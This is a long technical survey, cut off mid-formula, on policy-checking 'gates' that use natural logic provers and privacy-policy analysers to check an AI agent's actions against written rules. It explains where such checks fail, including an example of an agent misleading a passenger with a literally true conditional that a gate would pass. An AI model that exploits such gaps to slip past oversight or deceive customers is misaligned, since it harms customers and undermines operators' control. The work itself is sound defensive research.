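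Cao ran three language models four times on each task. They succeeded in 37% of attempts on the seven airline tasks that a loophole affected and in 51% on the rest. GPT-5, the strongest of the three, dropped most, from 64.5% to 32.1%. Because the benchmark accepts only one answer per task, part of that drop comes from models that chose a different defensible reading. No retail task was affected, since the retail software closes the gaps. Once an agent has modified the items in an order, the order's status changes and the software rejects further changes. The airline software leaves most such checks to the agent. The airline policy is also more complicated, with 24 "if" clauses to the retail policy's 13, and Cao points out that two policies aren't enough to separate these causes. Still, an operator who can build a limit into the software has less need to prove anything about the written rule.

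The four airline rules that involve the whole policy are classed as "not covered", but a gate that checked all the other rules would already do most of what three of them require. Two of those three tell the agent to make sure that the rules are met before it calls the booking software, and the other tells it to deny requests that are against the policy. The fourth rule requires a transfer to a human agent if and only if the request is outside the agent's powers. It is harder to handle because it depends on everything the agent could have done instead.

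Vague words are a problem for every method. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that turns policies into program code, mentions "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as rules that are hard to check. Natural logic can still draw some conclusions from a rule that contains a vague word. From "No agent issues an unreasonable refund", a prover can derive "No agent issues an unreasonable cash refund", whatever "unreasonable" means. But it cannot replace "a $400 refund" with "an unreasonable refund" unless somebody has supplied the fact that a $400 refund is unreasonable. When the code in *interwhen* lacks information, it can return "unknown" instead of "true" or "false". A gate could do the same for vague rules and pass the decision to a person or a learned judge.

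### Restricting the language of the policy

An operator could avoid many of these problems by writing the policy in a controlled language, a subset of English with fixed sentence patterns and fixed meanings. Logicians have worked out how hard it is to reason in several such subsets, which they call fragments. Pratt-Hartmann and Moss studied six in *Logics for the Relational Syllogistic* (2008). The table gives an example of each in the company's vocabulary.

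| The sentences may contain | Example | Deciding what follows |
|---|---|---|
| "every", "some", "no" and nouns | No invoice is a brochure | NLogSpace-complete |
| the same, plus negated nouns | Every non-employee is a visitor | NLogSpace-complete |
| the same as the first row, plus transitive verbs | No agent deletes any backup | NLogSpace-complete |
| transitive verbs, plus relative clauses in the subject | Everything that deletes a backup deletes a file | co-NP-complete |
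| transitive verbs, plus negated nouns | Some agent emails every non-client | ExpTime-complete |
| all of these | Everything that emails a non-client alerts a manager | ExpTime-complete |

A computer can solve NLogSpace-complete problems quickly, even with very long lists of sentences. For co-NP-complete problems, all known methods take exponentially long in the worst case, and for ExpTime-complete problems, every possible method does.

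Later rows in such a table would cover the wordings that policies use. *More fragments of language*, by Pratt-Hartmann and Third, covers verbs with two objects, such as "send", as well as relative clauses and pronouns. The company's original rule needs only a verb of this kind, and its fragment can be decided in polynomial time, which is manageable. Adding relative clauses ("an outside company that has no contract") makes the problem NExpTime-complete, which is harder than the problems in the last two rows. Adding pronouns as well, as in "No agent sends a record to a company that has not requested it", makes the problem undecidable, so no program can give the right answer in every case. This holds even if each pronoun always refers to the nearest possible noun.

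Numbers also make checking computationally hard. Pratt-Hartmann, in *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments*, considers sentences with "at least *n*" and "at most *n*". Testing whether a set of them can all be true is NP-complete if they contain only nouns and NExpTime-complete if they also contain transitive verbs, as the passenger limit does.

These results describe the worst case over arbitrarily many sentences, whereas a gate compares one rule with one action. Even large sets of sentences are often easy to check. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, generated random sets of sentences from five fragments. It was hard to predict whether the sentences in a set could all be true together only within a narrow range of set sizes. Smaller sets were almost certainly consistent, and larger ones almost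 certainly contradictory. The worst case is more relevant if an operator wants to check a whole policy for contradictions before using it, but that check can run overnight.

Pratt-Hartmann and Moss also proved a more troublesome result about the two ExpTime-complete fragments. No finite set of syllogism-like rules can derive every valid conclusion in them, even if a proof may assume the opposite of its conclusion and derive a contradiction. A prover built only from such rules would therefore miss some valid conclusions once a policy combined transitive verbs with nouns like "non-client".

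For a gate, a controlled policy language might have rules like these:

- Each sentence contains one ban, one duty or one permission.
- Conditions and exceptions go in the sentence they limit.
- Writers repeat the noun instead of using a pronoun.
- Every noun and verb comes from a list of defined terms, and a number or a named decision-maker replaces each vague word.

Rewriting an existing policy in this way can change its meaning. "Do not add checked bags that the user does not need" might become "No agent adds a checked bag that the user has not requested". The new rule can be checked, but it lets an agent sell users bags they don't need by persuading them to request them. Translating the policy into a formal language carries the same risk, but here the person responsible for baggage policy can read the new sentence and object to it. Cao recommends similar repairs, since one clarifying sentence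 in the policy would settle the upgrade question for every future case.

### What readers take a rule to mean

Readers can infer more from a clearly worded policy than it logically implies. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that valid inference is a poor test of whether a claim misleads people, and they include natural logic among the methods affected. Suppose a fact-checker's only evidence is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It can validly derive "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%". Readers will think that other countries may face higher tariffs, but there is no evidence for this.

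Their example with "if" relies on classical logic, in which a conditional is true whenever its main clause is. The same fact about France therefore implies "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%". Readers will take this to mean that lower interest rates would prevent the increase. Linguists use the term "conditional perfection" for this habit of reading "if" as "if and only if". Replacing phrases produces the sentence with "or", because "France or some other European countries" is broader than "France", but it wouldn't produce this conditional.

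The paper argues from examples and earlier studies of reasoning, and reports no experiment on how often fact-checkers are misled. Its objection is also somewhat weaker when applied to a gate. A fact-checker approves sentences for people to read, while a gate derives sentences only to find a conflict and then discards them, so a misleading intermediate step does no harm if the final conflict is real.

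The same difficulty arises when the gate interprets the rules, because people who write rules have the same habits as other writers. Under the airline policy, a flight "can be cancelled if any of the following is true", and four conditions follow. Read literally, this doesn't specify what happens when none of them holds, so a default-allow gate would allow the cancellation. Any employee would read the "if" as "only if". A default-deny gate correctly blocks the cancellation because no rule permits it. Rule writers don't always leave "only if" unstated, though. The policy's compensation section uses similar "if" clauses but ends by explicitly forbidding compensation for any other reason.

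"Or" can cause the opposite mistake. The benchmark's retail policy requires refunds to go to "the original payment method, or an existing gift card". Readers infer that either is acceptable. Read strictly, the sentence imposes a duty that either refund would fulfil but doesn't give permission for either one, so a default-deny gate might block both. "And" can imply an order of events. Agents must "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation" before they change a booking. Natural logic ignores the order of the two steps, so an agent that asked for a "yes" and listed the details afterwards would pass.

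Chan and colleagues suggest using a language model to list the conclusions that readers would draw from a claim, and checking those too. An operator could do this once for each rule in a policy, before the gate goes into use, and decide which conclusions to add as separate rules. Chan and colleagues doubt that users of a fact-checker would reliably inspect its reasoning, especially at scale. This doubt applies less to an operator reviewing 57 rules than to readers facing a constant stream of claims.

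Their objection applies fully to rules about what an agent tells customers. Suppose an airline has cancelled a flight and owes the passenger a full refund whether or not they buy insurance. An agent writes, "If you buy our travel insurance today, you will get a full refund," and the passenger pays $30 for insurance they didn't need to get the refund. The agent's sentence is true in classical logic, so a gate that only compared it with the facts would find no conflict with a rule against false statements.

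## Where the facts about what counts as what come from

Two of the five edits in the Acme derivation need only the meanings of "no", "some" and "the". The other three each need a fact from outside the logic: that the March invoices are customer records, that emailing is sending, and that Acme is an outside company.

If any of these facts is missing, the gate misses the violation. A checker that has no fact relating "customer records" to "the March invoices" has to record that step as #, and no later edit restores the conflict. A false fact causes the opposite error. If someone has listed the product brochure as a customer record, the same valid steps block a harmless email.

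### Three kinds of fact

| Fact | Kind | What it depends on | Possible source | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing is sending | dictionary | ordinary English | WordNet | rarely |
| Invoices are customer records | organisation-specific | the company's definition of "customer records" | an ontology that the company maintains | when the company revises its definitions |
| Acme is an outside company | current state | who owns Acme today | a live database of business contacts | on any day |

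WordNet is a large database that links English words to more general and more specific ones. An ontology, in the sense used here, does the same for the terms of one field or organisation. WordNet can't show whether an invoice is a customer record, because one company may use "customer record" for everything it holds about a customer and another only for contact details. A company also has to decide what some verbs cover, such as whether giving Acme a link to a shared folder counts as sending.

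The gate needs to look up facts about the current state when the agent proposes the call. If the company buys Acme, Acme stops being an outside company that day, and a gate that uses last month's copy of the contacts list will block legitimate emails. The gate also needs to look up whether `inv_0326.zip` still contains the March invoices, since someone may have replaced the file's contents.

The closest working precedent for a gate that depends on such facts comes from research on mobile apps. Companies publish privacy policies in which they state, in ordinary prose, which personal data they collect and who receives it. Researchers have built programs that compare these policies with what the apps transmit.

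### Turning a privacy policy into tuples

*PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that looks for contradictions within a policy. The program reduces each relevant sentence to a tuple, which lists in a fixed order who acts, what they do, which data is involved, and who receives it. For example, "We share personal information with advertisers" becomes (we, share, personal information, advertisers).

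The action can also be negative. PolicyLint finds the negation in the sentence's parse and passes it on to dependent verbs, so in "We do not require you to disclose any personal information", the verb "disclose" becomes negative. An exception to a denial gets its own tuple, so if a company denies sharing demographic data with advertisers "except for AdMob", PolicyLint produces a denial for advertisers and an affirmation for AdMob. In 28.2% of the policies Andow and colleagues studied, a "not" was more than one word away from its verb, so a search for pairs such as "not share" would have missed it.

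PolicyLint then simplifies each tuple to a recipient, "collect" or "not collect", and a type of data. A statement that the company shares data with advertisers becomes two statements, one that the company collects the data and one that advertisers collect it.

To compare statements, the program needs facts such as "an email address is personal information" and "AdMob is an advertiser". Andow and colleagues found that general-purpose ontologies lack many of these relations, so they extracted the relations from the policies. Companies often explain a term by example, as in "demographic information, such as your age and gender". PolicyLint searches for nine patterns of this sort and builds one ontology for data and another for recipients. If some policies place *x* under *y* and others place *y* under *x*, it keeps the more common version. People still did part of the work by hand, including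 marking synonyms and listing the verbs that count as sharing. That list contains "send" but not "email", so PolicyLint wouldn't classify "We email your records to our partners" as a statement about sharing.

With the ontologies in place, an affirmation can cover the same data as a denial, narrower data or broader data. The recipient can vary in the same three ways, which gives nine combinations. In the table, "narrower" and "broader" describe the affirmation relative to the denial.

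| | Same data | Narrower data | Broader data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same recipient** | contradiction | contradiction | narrowing |
| **Narrower recipient** | contradiction | contradiction | narrowing |
| **Broader recipient** | narrowing | contradiction | narrowing |

"Narrowing" means that the denial is an exception to a broad affirmation, as when a company collects personal information but not names. All of the five contradictions except the one in the bottom row follow the pattern of the Acme derivation, in which a conflict remains after any number of narrowings. For the bottom row, suppose Company X is an advertiser, and a policy denies that the company collects personal information but affirms that advertisers collect email addresses. By the join table, these statements conflict only if "advertisers" means every advertiser.

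Andow and colleagues ran PolicyLint on the policies of 11,430 popular Android apps and found potential contradictions in 14.2% of them. In one policy, the company behind a recipe app denied collecting "personally identifiable information" but later mentioned collecting the user's email address. When the researchers wrote to the companies, three corrected their policies. Another replied that an email address is personal only if it contains the person's name. A prover can't settle this dispute because it is about an organisation-specific fact.

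Andow and colleagues checked 510 of the contradictions that PolicyLint reported by hand and rejected 14, a precision of 97.3%. But they had chosen which types of contradiction to check, and they counted many cases as contradictions that other readers would not. In the 2023 paper *PoliGraph*, Cui, Trimananda and colleagues examined all 86 contradictions that PolicyLint reported in a random sample of 200 policies and judged 79 to be false alarms.

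Across the full set of policies, PolicyLint's most common problem was treating different actions as the same one. It reported a contradiction when a policy said that a company shared data with third parties but didn't sell it. Selling is one way of sharing, so a company can share data without selling any. A natural logic prover with the relation sell ≤ share would correctly return "neutral". PolicyLint also ignored purposes ("not for advertising") and restrictions to certain people ("not from minors").

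### Comparing the policy with what the app sends

Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2020), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, combined PolicyLint with observations of real apps. Their program, PoliCheck, works in five steps:

1. An automated tool operates the app on a modified version of Android, which logs each access to sensitive data and captures the network traffic.
2. PoliCheck records each transmission of sensitive data as a data flow, consisting of a type of data and an internet address.
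3. It looks up who owns the address, using a list of 144 advertisers and 40 analytics companies. For example, `cdp.cloud.unity3d.com` belongs to Unity, which makes software for games. PoliCheck also checks whether the address belongs to the app's own developer, by comparing it with the app's identifier and the address of its privacy policy.
4. It selects the policy statements that cover the flow.
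5. It classifies the flow according to those statements.

Step 3 supplies the counterpart of "Acme is an outside company". For step 4, let *d* stand for the type of data and *e* for the recipient. The statements that cover a flow *f* are those in the policy *P* with the same terms or broader ones:

$$P_f = \{\,p \in P : d_f \le d_p \text{ and } e_f \le e_p\,\}$$

The study covered 13,796 apps and 45,603 data flows.

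| Result | Statements that cover the flow | Flows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear disclosure | an affirmation with the exact data and recipient, and no denial | 223 | 0.5% |
| Vague disclosure | an affirmation in broader terms, and no denial | 25,578 | 56.1% |
| Omitted disclosure | none | 14,409 | 31.6% |
| Incorrect disclosure | a denial, alone or as an exception to a broader affirmation | 1,930 | 4.2% |
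| Ambiguous disclosure | statements that contradict each other | 3,463 | 7.6% |

Up to 42.4% of the apps had at least one omitted or incorrect disclosure. For instance, the developer of the game Furby Boom denied in its policy that its apps sent the device ID to anyone, but the game sent the phone's IMEI, a hardware identifier, to Unity. PoliCheck needed two facts to find this conflict: an IMEI is a device ID, and Unity is a third party. Comparing the policy with what the game sent has the same form as comparing the company's rule with the Acme email.

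PoliCheck's results correspond closely to a gate's verdicts. An incorrect disclosure resembles a violated prohibition, and an omitted one resembles an action that no permission covers, which a default-deny gate would stop. A vague disclosure resembles a broad permission applied to a special case. The main difference is that PoliCheck examines data after an app has sent it.

A checker needs information about who receives the data. Andow and colleagues estimated that, without it, a checker would wrongly accept data flows in up to 38.4% of the apps. In most of these errors, it would match data sent to an advertiser with a statement about what the developer itself collects.

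They also checked a sample of PoliCheck's results by hand. Excluding the flows they were unsure about, they agreed with 139 of 153, a precision of 90.8%. PoliCheck was right about 35 of 38 incorrect disclosures but only 18 of 25 omitted ones. Most of the errors on omitted disclosures occurred because PoliCheck had missed a passage that disclosed the flow. Cui and colleagues later estimated that PolicyLint, which supplies PoliCheck's policy statements, finds only about 30% of the statements about common types of data. Since omissions far outnumber incorrect disclosures, the true share of apps with a wrong or missing disclosure is probably well below 42.4%.

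PoliCheck's facts about companies have gaps too. Its list of companies is fixed, and Andow and colleagues left out flows whose recipient they couldn't identify. The program also has no record of which other companies the app's developer owns, so it can misclassify a sister company as an outsider. Unlike a study, a gate must still handle an email whose recipient it can't identify, and asking a person is the safest choice.

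Sometimes the facts reveal a conflict that isn't visible in the policy. A policy may state that analytics providers receive a device ID and that advertisers don't. Those statements are consistent until an app sends the ID to Flurry, which is both an advertiser and an analytics provider. PoliCheck classifies that flow as ambiguous. The rules about auditors and about sending records abroad conflict in the same way when an auditor is abroad, and reviewing the rules in advance wouldn't necessarily reveal the conflict.

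### Whose definition counts

PolicyLint pools definitions from thousands of policies, so a common definition can override the one a particular company uses. Cui and colleagues therefore use two separate ontologies, a local one containing only the relations stated in one policy and a global one containing outside knowledge. In their study, the global ontology's data types came from California's consumer privacy law and its recipients came from public lists of companies. The global ontology can fill gaps in the local one and show where a policy's definitions are unusual.

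In 25.5% of the policies, at least one definition differed from the law-based ontology. For example, 123 policies classed a user's location as non-personal information. Other terms had no clear meaning. The program found an explanation of "technical information" in only 126 of the 311 policies that used it.

A gate needs the same separation. The operator's definitions should determine what its rules cover, just as the airline's definition of basic economy overrides the usual reading of "basic". Comparing those definitions with an outside ontology can then show which ones are worth rechecking. This comparison matters most where a law defines the term, because a company can decide what "customer records" means in its internal rules but can't make location data non-personal by defining it that way.

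Cui and colleagues also connect statements from different parts of a policy. Their program builds a graph in which the points are data types and recipients, and the links are "collects" and "includes". For instance, the travel company Kayak lists device information as a kind of personal information in one section, and mentions disclosing personal information to travel partners in another. By following the links, the program infers that travel partners may receive device information.

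On 200 policies that Cui and colleagues had annotated by hand, the program found 70.6% of the statements about 12 common types of data, against PolicyLint's 30.4%. Its precision was also higher, at 96.9% against 91.8%. When they switched off the component that extracts relations such as "personal information includes device information", recall fell to 37.9%, a loss of nearly half of what the program had found.

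The graph didn't solve the problem of false contradictions. Cui and colleagues extended it to distinguish between actions, purposes and children's data, then checked the 211 conflicts that remained from PolicyLint's list and found that only 53 were real. Most of the others involved distinctions that the graph still didn't represent, such as whether data is collected "when you visit the site" or "when you sign up".

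### Adding conditions and a language model

*PoliCond* (Feng, Lu and Pan, 2025) added a position for conditions to the tuple. A social network's statement that it doesn't knowingly collect personal information from children under 13 becomes (we, not collect, personal information, children). This is compatible with (we, collect, personal information, any condition), because the denial is an exception to the broader statement. However, an unconditional denial counts as contradicting a statement that the company collects the information under a particular condition.

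Conditions have an ontology of their own, which places "under 13" under "children" and "children" under "any condition". Combining two conditions gives a narrower one:

$$(c_1 \text{ and } c_2) \le c_1 \qquad\qquad (c_1 \text{ and } c_2) \le c_2$$

PoliCond uses a language model to extract the tuples. Before each request, PoliCond searches the sentence for terms from its ontologies and gives them to the model as candidates. Afterwards it converts the model's answer into the ontologies' standard terms, and repeats the request if the answer has the wrong format.

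On a set of policies from Cui and colleagues' study, PoliCond reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 88.6%, against 58.2% for PoliGraph. The comparison probably overstates PoliCond's advantage, since PoliGraph scored higher in its own paper, under a different evaluation. When Feng and colleagues removed the candidates and the conversion to standard terms, PoliCond's recall fell from 81.4% to 29.5%. Some of that drop may have occurred only because the model described the right data in words the scoring didn't match. But a gate also needs standard terms, because a prover can't use a fact about "customer records" if the model writes "client files" and nothing links the two.

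In a manual check that included the conditions, PoliCond got 138 of 173 affirmations right but only 7 of 15 denials. Fifteen cases are few, and the language model, DeepSeek-V3, is well behind current ones. But prohibitions are denials, so mistakes on them are the worst kind for a gate to make. False alarms also remained common, with three reviewers confirming only 69 of 250 reported contradictions. Checking each extracted rule and its parse in advance would catch many of these errors.

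### Learning missing facts from examples

A program that mines definitions can find only the facts that somebody has written down. *Learning as Abduction* (Abzianidze, 2020) shows how a natural logic prover, LangPro, can infer some of the missing facts from sentence pairs that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The method is abduction, which is reasoning from an outcome to the explanation that fits it best. When LangPro can't prove a pair labelled entailment or contradiction, it works backwards to find the lexical relations that would have completed the proof.

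Suppose an operator has labelled the Acme email a violation, and the prover has every relevant fact except that invoices are customer records. The derivation stops at the step that needs this fact, so the prover can propose the missing relation.

Usually several relations would complete a proof, and many of them are false. LangPro therefore applies a series of filters:

- The new relations must be consistent with the ones it already has and with the sentences in the example.
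- Each relation must connect phrases of the same type, such as two nouns or two verbs.
- A smaller set of relations is better than a larger one that contains it.
- Adding the relations must solve more training examples than it spoils.

The prover adds the best set to its knowledge and repeats the process until it learns nothing new.

Abzianidze tested the method on SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of short sentences, split about evenly between training and testing. Learning raised LangPro's accuracy from 83.0% to 84.4%, or 67 more correct answers, and its recall from 62.2% to 67.9%. Precision fell from 97.6% to 94.3%, so the share of its entailment and contradiction verdicts that were wrong rose from 2.4% to 5.7%. For a gate, that would mean more than twice the proportion of mistaken blocks.

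The learned relations themselves were much less reliable than these scores suggest. Abzianidze sorted the 312 relations that LangPro had learned with a single parser:

| Judgement | Share | Example of a learned relation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26.6% | "add *x* to *y*" excludes "remove *x* from *y*" |
| Wrong | 28.8% | star ≤ sky |
| Reversed | 28.9% | look at ≤ stare at |
| True only in some contexts | 15.7% | in the dark ≤ at night |

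LangPro learned that a star is a kind of sky from a pair in which looking toward the stars entailed looking toward the sky. The inference is reasonable, but this false claim was the smallest change that explained it. Other errors came from incorrect labels. Somebody had marked "Someone is drilling a hole" as entailing that a man is drilling one, so LangPro learned that every person is a man.

False relations did limited harm on SICK because the test sentences resemble the training sentences, but they could do more harm in a gate. Suppose a reviewer labels an email that sends a brochure to Acme as a violation because the product is still secret, but the closest written rule is the one about customer records. The prover could then learn that brochures are customer records and block every brochure addressed to an outside company. The last filter would prevent this only if the training examples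 included enough brochure emails labelled as harmless. Reversed relations are also dangerous. If the prover learned that sending is a kind of emailing, rather than the other way round, a rule against emailing invoices would stop an agent from sending them by post.

When Abzianidze removed the WordNet relations, the prover's accuracy fell by 2.44 percentage points, even though it could still learn from the examples. Language models could also supply such relations, but they make errors too.

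An operator could still use abduction to find gaps, as long as a person approves each fact before the gate relies on it. The person in charge of customer data can answer "Is a brochure a customer record?" in seconds. Facts about the current state shouldn't come from old examples, because a prover that learned from last year's emails that Acme is an outside company would still treat it as one after the operator's company had bought Acme.

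## The provers and their scores on inference datasets

The Acme derivation depended on a good choice of edits. If it had gone through "a file", it would not have shown the conflict. A program has to find a good sequence of edits by itself, and the number of possible edits grows with its vocabulary. NatLog, NaturalLI, LangPro and MonaLog are four natural logic provers that do this in different ways. Their scores on public datasets are the most direct evidence of how well a prover in a gate might do.

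### NatLog and NaturalLI

MacCartney and Manning implemented their method in a program called NatLog. It takes a list of edits from another source, such as a program that aligns the phrases of the two sentences, rather than searching for them. For each edit, NatLog predicts the lexical relation with a model trained on examples. Hand-written patterns then find words such as "no" in the parse and estimate how much of the sentence each one affects. NatLog projects and joins the relations as in the Acme table. Because the lexical relations are predictions, a step in a NatLog derivation can be only probable.

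*NaturalLI* (Angeli and Manning, 2014) describes a prover that decides whether a new statement is true by searching for support in a database of 270 million short statements. The prover edits the new statement until it matches one in the database. To test "No carnivores eat animals", for instance, it changes "no" to "the", "carnivores" to "cat" and "animals" to "a mouse". If the database contains "The cat ate a mouse", the new statement is false.

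During the search, NaturalLI has to keep track of the verdict so far. Angeli and Manning showed that three states are enough for this, because the seven relations in the join table fall into three groups that behave alike. The table gives the new state after an edit with each relation, reading from the known statement to the one under test. (NaturalLI applies it in reverse.)

| State so far | ≡ | ⊏ | ⊐ | ⋏ | ∣ | ⌣ | # |
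|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **entailment** | entailment | entailment | unknown | contradiction | contradiction | unknown | unknown |
| **contradiction** | contradiction | unknown | contradiction | entailment | unknown | entailment | unknown |
| **unknown** | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The first edit in the Acme derivation is a negation (⋏), which puts the derivation in the contradiction state. It stays there because the other four edits are all narrowings (⊐). No edit leads out of the unknown state.

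NaturalLI can also take steps that are only probably valid, at a price:

$$\text{cost of a step} \;=\; f \cdot \theta_{t,v,p}$$

Here *f* measures how far apart the two words are. For example, *f* is 0.37 for the step from "cat" to "feline" and 0.43 for the step from "cat" to "dog", which the program treats as a rough synonym because the two words occur in similar contexts. The weight θ, which the program learns from data, depends on the type of edit *t*, the current state *v* and the polarity *p* of the word. When a step would lead to the unknown state, NaturalLI can stay in its current state and incur a larger penalty. The total penalty indicates how much to trust the verdict.

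A gate should not block an action on such a verdict alone, since "brochure" and "invoice" also occur in similar contexts. It could send the action to a person instead. The direction of the search would help an operator with thousands of rules, because a prover could start from the action description and look for any conflicting rule instead of testing the rules one by one. It would still have to reach the exact wording of a rule, apart from inflections such as "ate" for "eat".

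### LangPro's search for a counterexample

LangPro first runs a CCG parser on each sentence. It then repairs some common parsing errors and converts the result into a logical form that keeps the original words. The last step uses a tableau, a proof method that assumes the opposite of what it wants to prove and checks whether that is possible. To prove that two sentences contradict each other, LangPro assumes that both are true and works out what would follow. Abzianidze, in *A Pure Logic-Based Approach to Natural Reasoning*, gives this example:

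1. Some runner who adores Mary won. (assumption)
2. Every athlete who loves Mary lost. (assumption)
3. Call the runner *c*. Then *c* is a runner, *c* adores Mary and *c* won. (from 1)
4. One of the following must be true. (from 2)
   - *c* lost. This is impossible, because *c* won, and winning excludes losing.
   - *c* is not an athlete. This is impossible, because *c* is a runner, and runner ≤ athlete.
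   - *c* does not love Mary. This is impossible, because *c* adores Mary, and adore ≤ love.

Every branch ends in an impossibility, so the two sentences can't both be true. A tableau for the company's rule and the Acme email would have the same shape, and its branches would close using the same facts as before (for example, that emailing is sending). Without the fact that Acme is an outside company, one branch would stay open. Abzianidze points out that an open branch describes a possible counterexample, which here would be a situation where Acme is not an outside company. A "neutral" verdict could therefore come with a hint about which fact to check.

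*LANGPRO* (Abzianidze, 2017) describes the program in more detail. The program has about 80 inference rules and takes word relations from WordNet. It builds one tableau to test for entailment and another to test for contradiction, and stops after a set number of steps. It took an average of 3.5 seconds to classify 100 pairs of sentences on an eight-processor machine, using ready-made parses, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for a gate.

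Unlike MacCartney and Manning's method, LangPro can combine several premises and apply De Morgan's laws. But if the premises it combines contradict each other, both tableaux close and LangPro returns "neutral". A default-allow gate that gave LangPro all its rules at once would therefore allow every action whenever two of the rules conflicted.

### MonaLog's lists of sentences

MonaLog works forwards from a premise. It marks the polarity of each phrase with ccg2mono and makes every replacement that the marks allow, to produce a list of entailed sentences. For each of these it also generates contradictions, by swapping "no" and "some" at the start, by changing "a", "the" or "every" to "no" before the object, or by adding or removing "not". MonaLog returns "entailment" if the sentence being tested is among the entailed sentences, "contradiction" if it is among the contradictions, and "neutral"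 otherwise.

The sentence being tested must match a generated one almost word for word, so MonaLog first turns passive sentences into active ones and "There is no man singing" into "No man is singing". By default it makes at most two replacements, so it would miss the Acme email, which requires more. A deeper search takes longer because the lists of generated sentences grow with each round. If ten replacements were possible at every step, two rounds would give up to 100 sentences and four rounds up to 10,000. MonaLog limits this growth by using a WordNet relation only when both of its words appear in the sentence pair.

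### The datasets

| Dataset | Size | Origin | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FraCaS | 346 problems | a research consortium in the 1990s | nine topics in semantics, including quantifiers, plurals, adjectives and ellipsis |
| RTE3 | 800 test pairs | the third in a series of public challenges that began in 2005 | whether a reader would infer a statement from a longer, more natural text |
| SICK | about 10,000 pairs | captions of photos and videos, which researchers altered (2014) | how the meanings of words combine in short sentences |
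| MED | 5,382 pairs | Yanaka and colleagues (2019) | monotonicity |

In RTE3, a prover only has to decide whether the first text entails the second, while in FraCaS and SICK it must also separate contradictions from neutral pairs. The problems in FraCaS resemble exercises in a logic textbook, and about 45% of them have more than one premise. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) warn that FraCaS is too small to support general conclusions. Developers have also usually seen its problems while building their systems, so Abzianidze (2016), in *Natural Solution to FraCaS Entailment Problems*, treats FraCaS scores as a measure of what a system can express, not of how it would do on new text.

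Of the four datasets, MED is the closest to what a gate for prohibitions needs. According to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), the phrase that changes is in a negative position in 3,272 of MED's 5,382 pairs, in a positive position in 1,818, and in neither in 292. Everything after "no" in the company's rule is also in a negative position. However, NatLog, NaturalLI and LangPro all predate MED, and MonaLog's developers tested it only on SICK.

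The same 2026 study used MED to check a rule-based program that marks polarity. After two rounds of revision against MED, the program agreed with the dataset on 88.3% of the pairs. The last revision introduced new mistakes on sentences with "only", a common word in policies ("Only managers may approve refunds"). Such words are difficult partly because, as *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) notes, semanticists still disagree about the monotonicity of "only" and "many".

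### The scores

The newest of these results dates from 2019, so the table is mostly of historical interest. Precision and recall cover entailment and contradiction verdicts together, except in the figures for MonaLog, RTE3 and NaturalLI. MonaLog's figures are averages over all three verdicts, so they can't be compared directly with LangPro's. The figures for RTE3 and NaturalLI come from yes-or-no tasks.

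| Prover | Tested on | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatLog (2009) | FraCaS, problems with one premise | 70% | 89% | – |
| NatLog (2009) | RTE3 | 59% | – | – |
| NaturalLI (2014) | common-sense facts | – | 91% | 49% |
| LangPro (2015), first version | SICK, original labels | 81.4% | 98.0% | 58.1% |
| LangPro (2015), improved version | SICK, original labels | 82.5% | 97.5% | 61.1% |
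| LangPro (2016) | FraCaS, four of nine sections | 85% | 94% | 81% |
| MonaLog (2019) | SICK, original labels | 77.2% | 83.8% | 70.7% |
| MonaLog (2019) | SICK, corrected labels | 81.7% | 89.9% | 74.2% |

The provers do best on the kind of reasoning they were designed for. In Abzianidze's comparison on the 44 single-premise FraCaS problems about quantifiers, NatLog answered 43 correctly (98%), NaturalLI 42 (95%) and LangPro 41 (93%). NatLog did much worse on topics such as ellipsis, which its method doesn't cover. It scored 59% on RTE3, only a little better than guessing between two answers. RTE3's texts are longer and require paraphrase and reasoning about time, as many policies do.

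In the four sections of FraCaS that Abzianidze used, LangPro found 14 of the 17 contradictions and reported no false ones. But one of its parsers wrongly parsed "at most ten" as modifying the whole sentence, which gave the words after it the wrong polarity. LangPro then concluded that if at most ten female commissioners spend time at home, at most ten commissioners do. A similar error in a rule could turn a limit on cash refunds into a limit on all refunds.

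Scores on SICK depend heavily on which labels are used. Kalouli and colleagues rechecked 3,016 of its sentence pairs and changed 409 labels. For instance, they changed the label for "A truck is quickly going down a hill" and "A truck is quickly going up a hill" from neutral to contradiction. Two of MonaLog's developers reviewed the 409 changes and agreed with only 246. They settled the rest by discussion and tested MonaLog on the resulting labels.

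Correcting the labels greatly raised the measured accuracy of contradiction verdicts, which matter most to a gate. *MonaLog* reports that 80.1% of the prover's contradiction verdicts were right by the original labels and 95.0% by the corrected ones. The corrected figure may overstate the prover's accuracy, because its developers helped to choose the labels and designed the prover to fit them. But the original labels are inconsistent. The right label for a pair like "A man is dancing" and "A woman is dancing" depends on whether both sentences describe the same dancer, and at least 17 such test pairs are labeled as contradictions while at least 19 are labeled as neutral.

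People agree with SICK's labels about 84% of the time. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that LangPro and only one other logic-based system had reached that level, and that LangPro's precision was 94%.

### What the SICK scores would mean for a gate

A precision of 97.5% sounds high enough for a gate. But almost 15% of the pairs in SICK's test set are contradictions, whereas violations should be rare among an agent's actions. To estimate how LangPro would do when they are rare, it helps to start from the counts that Abzianidze gives for the improved 2015 version:

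| Correct label | LangPro: entailment | LangPro: contradiction | LangPro: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (1,414 pairs) | 802 | 0 | 612 |
| Contradiction (720 pairs) | 1 | 501 | 218 |
| Neutral (2,793 pairs) | 25 | 7 | 2,761 |

A gate for prohibitions blocks an action only when the prover finds a contradiction. LangPro found 501 of the 720 contradictions, a recall *r* of 69.6%. It wrongly reported a contradiction for seven of the 2,793 neutral pairs, a false alarm rate *f* of 0.25%. If a share π of all actions break the rule, the precision of the gate's blocks is

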